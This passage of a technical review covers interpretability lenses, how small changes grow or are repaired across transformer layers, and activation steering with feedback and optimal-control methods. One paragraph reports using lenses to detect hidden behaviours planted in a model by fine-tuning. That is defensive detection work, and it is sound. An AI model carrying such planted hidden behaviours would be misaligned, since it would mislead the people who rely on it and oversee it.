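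*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the J-lens formula but replaces some of the derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. One rule treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Lengthening the vector doesn't change this result, so the true derivative multiplied by (3, 4) is (0, 0). With the divisor fixed at 5, the same multiplication gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the vector the next component receives.

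The R-lens revealed many concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared on the token "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Averaged over the test categories, the R-lens outperformed the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each type tested, and its advantage grew with model size.

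The changed rules no longer give true derivatives, so an R-lens reading isn't an average causal effect, and ablation tests are especially important. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens directions in nearly all the models. Removing the directions only in the first half of the layers gave the same ranking, except in two smaller mixture-of-experts models. This is good evidence that early layers contain usable concepts that the J-lens misses. If "Japan" is available by layer 2 and later steps need it, the useful band is also a poor guide to where a circuit begins.

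*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens changes which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but still assigns each token one direction in the same residual stream. The lens doesn't read from a different vocabulary or a separate part of the stream.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens combines the changed backward pass with a more selective average. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the method sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians in each one, and combines the eight resulting matrices using weights chosen to reveal known intermediate concepts. Clusters that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The result is still one matrix per layer, but it depends on labelled examples as well as ordinary text.

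Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether these lenses could find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They extracted the main directions in which the fine-tuned weights differed from the originals and decoded them into words. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the typical ranking of the target word within layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking over all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 settings. Some of the noise in J-lens readings therefore comes from the averaging and can be removed.

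Two other variants target different content. Ostrow and colleagues weight the later positions with a wave instead of equally, which picks out effects that alternate from token to token and would cancel in a plain average. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines the J-lens directions of many words for doubt and certainty to track a model's uncertainty. Adding the resulting directions to the residual stream made models hesitate even on simple questions.

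### Limits and attempts at replication

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. They also can't make sense of some readings in the useful band, and they don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

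*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that needs little compute. It classes the J-lens with methods that find a model's variables rather than its algorithms. In the arithmetic example, the lens reveals 21, 42 and 49 in order, but not which heads or neurons do the addition. The review accepts that the method has found something significant, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

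Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers can't inspect. In a commentary invited by Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on an open model. *J-Space* (2026) compared two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the finding that the concept appears earlier in the J-lens, but the comparison used only one prompt and didn't test whether the model used the concept.

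*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues had said they didn't know whether small models would show the same structure. If small models lack it, the shared directions that make concept swaps possible may develop only as models grow, and the J-lens would reveal little about how small transformers compute. Repeating the swaps and ablations on open models of different sizes from the same family would help settle this.

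## How a change to activations travels through later layers

When a researcher swaps "spider" for "ant" or removes an attention head, the change enters the residual stream at one depth and later layers respond to it. Measurements of this response seem to conflict. Jacobians, which describe the effects of tiny changes, show that the layers of trained models strongly amplify some of them. But larger changes often barely affect the output, and later layers partly compensate for a missing component.

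### Growth over a limited number of layers

Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small differences grow in a dynamical system, normally one that runs forever. For a network, Farid uses the finite-time version, which covers K layers:

Λ = (1/K) · ln σmax(J(K−1) · … · J(0))

Here σmax is the largest singular value of the product, the factor by which the layers together stretch a small change in the most sensitive direction. With an exponent of 0.1, such a change grows by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25, over 32 layers. If the exponent is negative, every small change shrinks.

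Suppose a layer doubles the first number in a residual stream of two numbers and halves the second. If the next layer does the same, a change to the first number grows fourfold, and the exponent (the average log growth per layer) is (ln 4)/2, or about 0.69. If the next layer instead halves the first number and doubles the second, the two layers together leave every change as it was, and the exponent is 0. Each layer's largest stretch is 2 in both cases, so the difference in overall growth comes from whether successive layers stretch the same direction.

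Eigenvalues can be misleading over a few layers. If all the eigenvalues of a matrix are below 1 in size, applying the matrix again and again eventually shrinks every input, but it may enlarge some inputs first. Take the matrix with rows (0.8, 2) and (0, 0.8), whose eigenvalues are both 0.8, and apply it repeatedly to the change (0, 1):

| Layers passed | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
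| 1 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 4.12 |
| 10 | 2.69 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.06 |

At first, each layer adds more to the first number from the second than the first loses by shrinking. The change (1, 0) has a second number of zero, so it only shrinks, by 20% per layer. This matrix is non-normal, meaning it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A normal matrix never stretches an input by more than the size of its largest eigenvalue. In this example, the change that grows at first would reach the output amplified if made four layers earlier, but would almost disappear if made 32 layers earlier.

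### Training makes layers more sensitive

Farid measured stretching in public training checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. The score for a single layer is the logarithm of its largest stretch minus the logarithm of the growth in the stream's length, so a layer that simply doubled everything would score zero. To compare single layers with the whole stack, Farid defined the coherence as

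κ = ln σmax(whole product) / sum of ln σmax(each layer)

This is 1 in the two-layer example where both layers stretch the same number, and 0 in the one where they cancel.

| Measure, from start to end of training | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

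In Pythia-70M, the amount by which a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction, relative to the stream, rose from about twofold to about tenfold. Stretching across the whole stack changed much less, because the directions that successive layers stretched most became less aligned. The whole-stack exponent of 1.1 per layer still gives a factor of more than 700 over six layers. That factor includes the growth of the stream, so part of it may be growth that normalisation cancels.

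These models are tiny by current standards, and Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) add in *Chaos in reason* that the attention and MLP sublayers expand small changes, while normalisation and the skip connection counteract the expansion.

### A few directions dominate

The layer Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed for Llama 3.1 8B come from a study of three models, which also covers OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each model, they multiplied the matrices together over the full depth and summarised the product by its effective rank. If its singular values are σ(i), then

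p(i) = σ(i)² / (sum of all σ²)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

A product that stretches two directions equally and erases the rest has an effective rank of 2. If it stretches one direction three times as much as the other, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.38.

The full product has an effective rank of 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 out of 2,560 in Gemma, and about 42 out of 4,096 in OLMo. OLMo's untrained starting weights are available as a control, and their effective rank was about 326, so training reduced it roughly eightfold. The true reduction may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only 512 directions when they multiplied the OLMo matrices, which capped the effective rank at 512.

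The effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the model's response to small changes. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. A product that stretches one direction 150-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 5.5, although no direction has shrunk.

To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each average Jacobian in Schur form,

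J = Q (Λ + N) Q*

where Q changes coordinates without changing lengths, Λ now stands for a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N is the non-normal part. In the 2 × 2 example, Λ holds the two values of 0.8 and N holds the 2. Without N, that matrix would shrink every change by 20% per layer. The researchers removed or doubled N in every layer and recalculated the effective rank of the product, using a slightly different calculation from the one above:

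| Non-normal part | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| As trained | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| Doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |

The same treatment had little effect on the untrained OLMo. The amount of non-normality isn't enough to explain the effect, because replacing N with random matrices of the same size raised Llama's effective rank to 216. So the particular structure that training produces concentrates the response. That structure also made the product several orders of magnitude larger, so the dominant directions stand out partly because the layers amplify them, not only because other directions fade. Even without N, though, Llama's effective rank was only 45, so the eigenvalues and the coordinates in Q must account for some of the concentration.

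Farid found that training made successive layers less aligned in Pythia, but it is unclear whether this happens generally. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The overlap was at chance level in Llama, but in OLMo it rose during training from chance to about twice that level. The Pythia and OLMo results could both be right, because Farid used a different measure, which follows the single most stretched direction through the whole stack.

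Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token by itself, so their product leaves out the effects that tokens have on each other through attention. Farid's Jacobians include those effects, but only for short texts.

Neither set of results shows what a large change will do. For the induction head and the toy circuit's gate, the slope underestimated the effect of a large change, but a slope can also overestimate it. If the response to a push of size x is tanh(10x), the slope at zero is 10, which predicts a response of 20 to a push of 2, but the actual response is about 1. The directions that matter most for small changes may therefore not be the ones that matter most for an ablation or a steering vector.

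### Flat regions with sharp edges

Sudden jumps turned up when researchers moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

A + α (B − A)

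and raised α from 0 to 1. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the final residual stream typically moved little at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, which Janiak and colleagues call stable regions.

Training produces these flat regions. Untrained models responded almost in proportion to α, and the jump grew steeper with more training and in larger models. The main experiments covered OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families but not in Gemma. They measured the residual stream before the unembedding, so the final softmax can't cause the flattening. No single neuron seems responsible, because hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign as the activation moved from one prompt to the other.

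For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in whether they ended with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its own total change, so a straight curve doesn't by itself show that the output changed little.

### Some directions break the plateau sooner

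Plateaus might be a sign of error correction. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which they call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference while still responding to the features that are actually active. It should therefore respond more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

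Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction with their length-preserving rotation, which turns an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. They rotated at layer 2 and measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement passes a threshold.

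They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p to the plateau-breaking angles:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the two pure directions break the plateau. With p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. With a larger p, a mixture needs a larger angle to break it.

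The candidate features were mainly contrastive directions, each the average difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent p was 2.30 for pairs of contrastive directions and 2.02 for pairs of random ones. Differences between randomly paired activations also gave 2.02, so using directions from real activations does not by itself raise p. For contrastive directions, p stayed above 2 in all six models tested, which came from different families and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

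The effect is consistent but small. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at 20 degrees when p is 2, at 21 degrees when p is 2.3, and at 29 degrees if the directions have fully independent thresholds. The effect could be stronger for true features than for these estimates of them. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

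Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge a possible explanation other than error correction. Natural activations may lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may return nearby points to that surface without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that didn't behave like features, so an exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature.

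### Why removing a component can understate its importance

Later layers often offset part of an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts that call for a fact. They calculated how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell. In most cases it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers may also have relied on the missing output.

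In the examples studied, removing an attention layer caused one later attention layer to contribute more, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. This happened even though training did not include dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and could have taught it to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families. In their example, removing a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score lowers the score by only 0.2. A researcher who measures heads by ablation would rank this head equal to one that directly adds 0.2 and whose removal triggers no self-repair.

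Later layers usually repair only part of the damage from an ablation, so ablation scores still tend to identify the most important components. They are more likely to be wrong about borderline ones. The scores cannot be corrected in a simple way, because the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

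A few neurons can do much of the repair. For one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair for more than 16% of tokens.

### Compensation that was there before the ablation

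Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single clear mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their view, some later components oppose an earlier one even in a normal run. Removing the earlier component also ends this opposition, and that looks like repair.

They tested the idea by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the answers. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value to their value for a matched statement with the opposite answer. On their scale, λ is +1 for the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 for the opposite value. If a later component switches on only after damage, its contribution to the correct answer should stay flat and then rise. If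 it opposes the core neurons all the time, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

For example, if own = 0.2 and γ = −0.7, the component follows the same rule throughout but lowers the margin by 0.5 in the normal run, raises it by 0.2 at the halfway point, and raises it by 0.9 after a full swap.

Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

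Setting a neuron to zero is a stronger intervention on some prompts than on others, which could explain some of the noise in earlier experiments. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. On a scale where the true value is λ = 1 and the false value is λ = −1, setting the neuron to zero pushes it to λ = −2, well past the false value. If the two values were 3 and −3, zero would be halfway between them. Because the strength of the ablation varies in this way, a later component that consistently counteracts changes can appear to do so erratically.

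The evidence comes mostly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights may therefore be lower elsewhere in the network. The response also levels off beyond λ = −1, so it is linear only within the normal range of the core neurons.

Opposition between layers is common even without an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that updates from neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas updates from layers further apart don't oppose each other on average. They suggest that one layer adds tentative content and the next selectively removes some of it. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) points out that they did not test this explanation, and connects the cancellation to gated neurons. The common gate function Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), is about −0.27 at x = −1 rather than zero. A neuron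 that strengthens a direction when its gate is open can therefore weaken it slightly when the gate is closed, which would produce opposition without any selective correction of mistakes.

### How amplification and plateaus fit together

A network can amplify small changes and still have plateaus, partly because it amplifies only some directions. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the part of a random change that lies within any given set of seven directions has about 4% of the change's length. If the layers stretched that part 100-fold and erased the rest, the change would grow only about fourfold. This doesn't explain the plateaus between real prompts, because the difference between two prompts' activations isn't random.

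A plateau is also flat only relative to the jump at its edge. In one of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's examples, the threshold was a movement of about 139 in the late stream. A rotation that moved the early stream by 1 and the late stream by 10 would be amplified tenfold, but would look almost flat on that scale. The same movement also turns a longer stream through a smaller angle, so if the stream's length grows more than tenfold, the late stream turns less than the early stream did, despite the tenfold amplification.

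Sharp edges require amplification, because if 90% of the output's movement happens within 10% of the path between two prompts, the slope there is nine times the average. The Jacobians described above were computed at natural activations, which usually lie inside plateaus, so they don't measure these edges. A direct comparison would be to rotate activations in Llama 3.1 8B towards the directions its Jacobian stretches most and measure how far they can rotate before leaving the plateau. Both research groups studied this model, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test those directions.

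Of the three accounts, iterative refinement most clearly predicted self-repair. In the refining toy network, each layer's update falls linearly as the margin rises. But every later layer of that network responds to a disturbance, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that most later attention layers did not. A refining network should also respond to a disturbance regardless of its cause. Ahmad and colleagues found some support for this, as the same directions responded when they disturbed the model with a very different method. However, that method may have weakened the same signal about truth.

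The circuit account predicted that a change would have little effect until it crossed a threshold, as it does at the edge of a plateau. Refinement towards a single target would shrink every error by the same factor, so there would be no plateau edges. Refinement towards several targets could produce plateaus if the layers moved each activation towards the nearest one. The exponent above 2 came from the theory of superposition, not from any of the three accounts, though it fits best with circuits that use specific directions.

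The path ensemble account explains the least. It fits the finding that most later attention layers change little after an ablation, but it predicts proportional responses and no repair beyond the effect of normalisation. If all the updates had been small and only weakly dependent on each other, the product of the Jacobians would have stayed close to the identity matrix, and its effective rank in Llama would have been near 4,096 instead of 6.7.

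## Steering with knowledge of later layers

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a vector to the residual stream. Later layers can amplify that vector, partly cancel it through self-repair, or not respond to it, so knowing what those layers do should help a researcher choose a better vector.

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. To make a model more honest, for instance, a researcher records h(l) for honest and dishonest answers and computes

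v = (mean of h(l) over honest answers) − (mean of h(l) over dishonest answers)

During generation, h(l) + αv replaces h(l). If the two means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and a strength α of 0.5 moves a stream of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4). The researcher still has to choose the layer, the strength and the token positions, and the three accounts recommend different settings:

| Account | Layer | Strength | Token positions |
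|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Late, or every layer, because later layers undo an early push | Enough to outlast the correction | Where the model makes the prediction |
| Path ensemble | Almost any | In proportion to the effect wanted | Where the model makes the prediction |
| Circuit | After the model writes the concept and before it uses it | Enough to cross a threshold | Wherever later components read the concept |

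### Choosing a layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared layers on questions with one-token answers, such as arithmetic and geography. Steering worked best at layers where the logit lens already gave the right answer. At layer 15 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, a small nonlinear decoder recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of the five kinds of question, but the logit lens recovered none. Steering at that layer had no effect. A vector meant to change "London" to "Paris" worked at layer 22 but failed in the middle of the network, where researchers usually steer. Across 24 sets of two-answer questions, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

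This favours late layers for steering facts, but it is little evidence of how the later computation works, because a late vector written in output coordinates adds directly to the answer's score even if no later layer responds to it. Refusal behaved differently, since a vector at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B was enough to change it. Billa also found that steering worked worse at layers where small random changes had a large effect on the output, though this correlation could reflect the layers' depth rather than their sensitivity.

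### The same vector can push the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. For about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), steering lowered the margin of the answer it was meant to promote. A lower margin doesn't always change the chosen answer, but steering that works well on average can still have the opposite effect on many questions.

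Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. If two examples give differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Braun (2026), concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for many behaviours. Steering could also be unreliable if a later component responds to the steering vector v differently depending on the prompt.

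Newer tests also found problems outside multiple-choice questions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model summarised text or wrote emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened their effects further and made the text less coherent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others. Passing the vector through a map of the later layers, learned from unsteered text, could predict the direction of a side effect, but the size depended mainly on the target behaviour.

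### Too weak and too strong

On an activation plateau, a weak steering vector does almost nothing and a stronger one causes a jump. Dose-response curves, which plot the effect against the steering strength α, often have this shape, but the softmax can produce it without a plateau. If an answer's logit margin over its only rival starts at −4 and rises by 1 with each unit of α, its probability goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The margin itself rises in a straight line, so plotting it or the movement of the residual stream is a better way to look for plateaus than plotting the probability.

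Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived an S-shaped curve for the probability of a concept in a simplified model. That model has no layers after the steering, so plateaus can't explain the curve's shape there. Experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the same shape, but they do not separate the contribution of the softmax from that of the later layers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also rejects a proportional response in its dose-response fits.

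Very strong steering erases the prompt. Each sublayer reads a normalised stream, so its updates stay bounded while αv keeps growing. For a vector added at every position, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that

logits → W · Norm(v) as α → ∞

whatever the prompt was. For example, a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the stream turns it by 84 degrees, which leaves it almost parallel to the vector.

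Prediction loss on ordinary text starts to rise well before that limit. In the simplified model, it grows as α² for small α, because a perfectly trained model already minimizes the loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same local U shape in real models. Usable steering strengths differ a lot between models. In the sycophancy tests in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the strongest separation from random vectors in Gemma came at a coefficient of 2,000, while some Qwen conditions degraded at 500.

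Steering more tokens also makes the output less fluent. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that perplexity and repetition in Gemma 2 2B rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Steering a few early tokens may be enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only a short prefix in OLMo 3 7B kept most of the control over the model's responses to harmful requests and preserved more of its general ability. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model write "Sorry" and then continue with a refusal, since every later token could attend to that first word.

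### Depth as time in a control problem

A controller measures the gap between a system's state and a target, then chooses a correction. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this to steering by treating the layers as time steps. The error r(l) is the difference between the mean activations of desired and undesired examples. Common methods add a multiple of this error, which makes them proportional controllers. PID Steering adds an integral term for accumulated error and a derivative term for its latest change:

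u(l) = Kp · r(l) + Ki · [r(0) + … + r(l−1)] + Kd · [r(l) − r(l−1)]

The average error then follows

r(l+1) = J(l) · [r(l) − u(l)] + w(l)

where J(l) is an average layer Jacobian and w(l) is everything the linear part leaves out, such as differences between prompts. Take a single number with J = 1, w = 1 and an initial error of 4. With Kp = 0.5 alone, the error goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and settles at 2, because each correction only offsets the new disturbance. Adding Ki = 0.1 removes the remaining error in the long run. The accumulated push first carries the error past zero, to about −0.26 after nine layers. The derivative term weakens the push while the error is falling, which limits this overshoot.

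Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in a randomly initialised 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B. A trained network gives the integral term less help than the example suggests, because the disturbance can change at every layer and there are only a few dozen layers in which to correct it. Their stability proof for the proportional and integral terms also assumes, for positive gains, that

M · |1 − Kp| + M · Ki < 1

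where M is the most that any average layer Jacobian stretches a change. If M is 10, Kp must be within 0.1 of 1 and Ki must be below 0.1. Steering can still be stable outside this range, but the proof no longer covers it.

PID Steering cut toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. Mean-AcT, the best earlier method, reached 0.68% and 1.21%, and the two methods' reported error ranges overlap. Mean-AcT computes its vectors one layer at a time so that each vector accounts for the steering at earlier layers. PID Steering also computes its corrections in advance from average errors, so it can't adjust when a particular prompt departs from the average.

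### Planning backwards from the last layer

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use the later layers' Jacobians to plan each correction, and the actual activation to set its size. Their method, Activation-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory. It linearises each block around the average activations of desired examples, so that a deviation δ from that path follows

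δ(l+1) ≈ J(l) · δ(l) + u(l)

The regulator minimises a cost that adds up the squared deviations, weighted by Q, and the squared corrections, weighted by R. Starting from the final weight S(L) = Q_T, it works backwards:

K(l) = [S(l+1) + R]⁻¹ · S(l+1) · J(l)

S(l) = Q + J(l)ᵀ · [S(l+1) − S(l+1) · (S(l+1) + R)⁻¹ · S(l+1)] · J(l)

S(l) is the future cost of a deviation at layer l, and K(l) is the gain, which determines how strongly to correct it. At run time, with v(l) now scaled to length 1, the correction at the last token is

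u(l) = [target(l) − v(l) · h(l)] · K(l) · v(l)

The target is λ times the distance between the two means at that layer, and the user chooses λ.

Consider two layers acting on a single number, with an initial deviation of 1. The first layer has a slope of 1. Only the final deviation counts (Q = 0, Q_T = 1), and R = 1:

| | Second layer doubles | Second layer halves |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at first layer | 0.67 | 0.11 |
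| First correction | −0.67 | −0.11 |
| Gain at second layer | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second correction | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Final deviation | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Final deviation without steering | 2 | 0.5 |

The regulator corrects early when the next layer would amplify the deviation, and mostly waits when that layer would shrink it. It also adjusts when the deviation differs from what was predicted. If the deviation after the first layer of the doubling network is 0.5 instead of 0.33, the second correction changes from −0.33 to −0.5, and the final deviation is 0.5. Keeping the planned correction would leave 0.67.

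### Toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues compared their method with several others, tuning each for the main measures. Setpoint-PID, their own control, is a PID controller that tracks the same target as their method using measured activations but no Jacobians. ODESteer is based on differential equations. Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that are toxic, and the truthfulness score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative.

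| Method | Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 14B | Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | Truthfulness, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.14 | 3.26 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Activation Addition | 0.56 | 0.16 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.72 | 3.64 | 47.0 | 55.8 |
| PID Steering | 0.70 | 3.52 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| ODESteer | 0.70 | 0.68 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.66 | 0.60 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
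| Activation-LQR | 0.12 | 0.12 | 63.6 | 76.3 |

Activation-LQR did best in every column, though only narrowly on truthfulness in Llama. PID Steering had no clear advantage over Mean-AcT on toxicity. Its truthfulness result for Llama is doubtful because the published table lists identical scores and errors for Gemma 2 2B, probably through a copying mistake.

Activation-LQR's gains came with drawbacks. Steering for truthfulness lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on MMLU from 78.8% to 71.7%. Steering against toxicity raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5 3B's text from 9.0 to 22.4. Its matrix multiplications slowed Llama 3 8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

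Comparing Activation-LQR with Setpoint-PID shows how much the Jacobians add. On highly toxic prompts, Llama 3 8B produced 1.3% toxic text with Activation-LQR and 2.7% with Setpoint-PID, at similar word variety. Gemma 2 2B produced 1.0% with Activation-LQR and 0.4% with Setpoint-PID, which also gave slightly more word variety. Planning through later layers doesn't seem to help every model equally, though word variety is an imperfect measure of coherence.

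### Are the Jacobians really similar across prompts?

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so Activation-LQR computes its gains once and reuses them. This works only if a layer responds to changes similarly across prompts. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared their strongest output directions, weighted by singular value. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle, where it was only around 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept. Other models gave comparable results.

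The score can be high for Jacobians that would need different gains. It ignores input directions, so these two matrices score a perfect 1:

rows (1, 0) and (0, 0)

rows (0, 1) and (0, 0)

Both matrices write only to the first number, but the first matrix responds to a change in the first number and the second to a change in the second number. A push of (1, 0) therefore passes through the first matrix, while the second maps it to zero. A single shared direction can also dominate the score. If each Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and 19 singular values of 1, sharing just the strongest direction gives a score of at least 0.84. This could plausibly happen in trained models because their effective rank is low. Comparing how the Jacobians respond to actual steering vectors would be a more relevant test.

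Similar Jacobians also don't guarantee accurate predictions for large changes. Patrawala and colleagues found errors of about 5% for changes smaller than a tenth of the activation vector's size. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a linear map that reproduces a model's output exactly, but only for the input it was computed from.

Gates and thresholds should cause the worst failures. Suppose a gate follows 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), and half of the prompts have x = 1 and half have x = −1. The slope is about 0.0005 on every prompt, but 2.5 at the average, x = 0. Gains computed at the average would therefore greatly overstate the gate's sensitivity to small pushes. Gains computed at each prompt would understate the effect of a push large enough to cross the threshold.

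The middle layers look like a weaker point than the ends of the network, where the measured similarity was highest. The ends turn the stream sharply, but this isn't a risk in itself, because a large turn that is the same on every prompt is perfectly linear.

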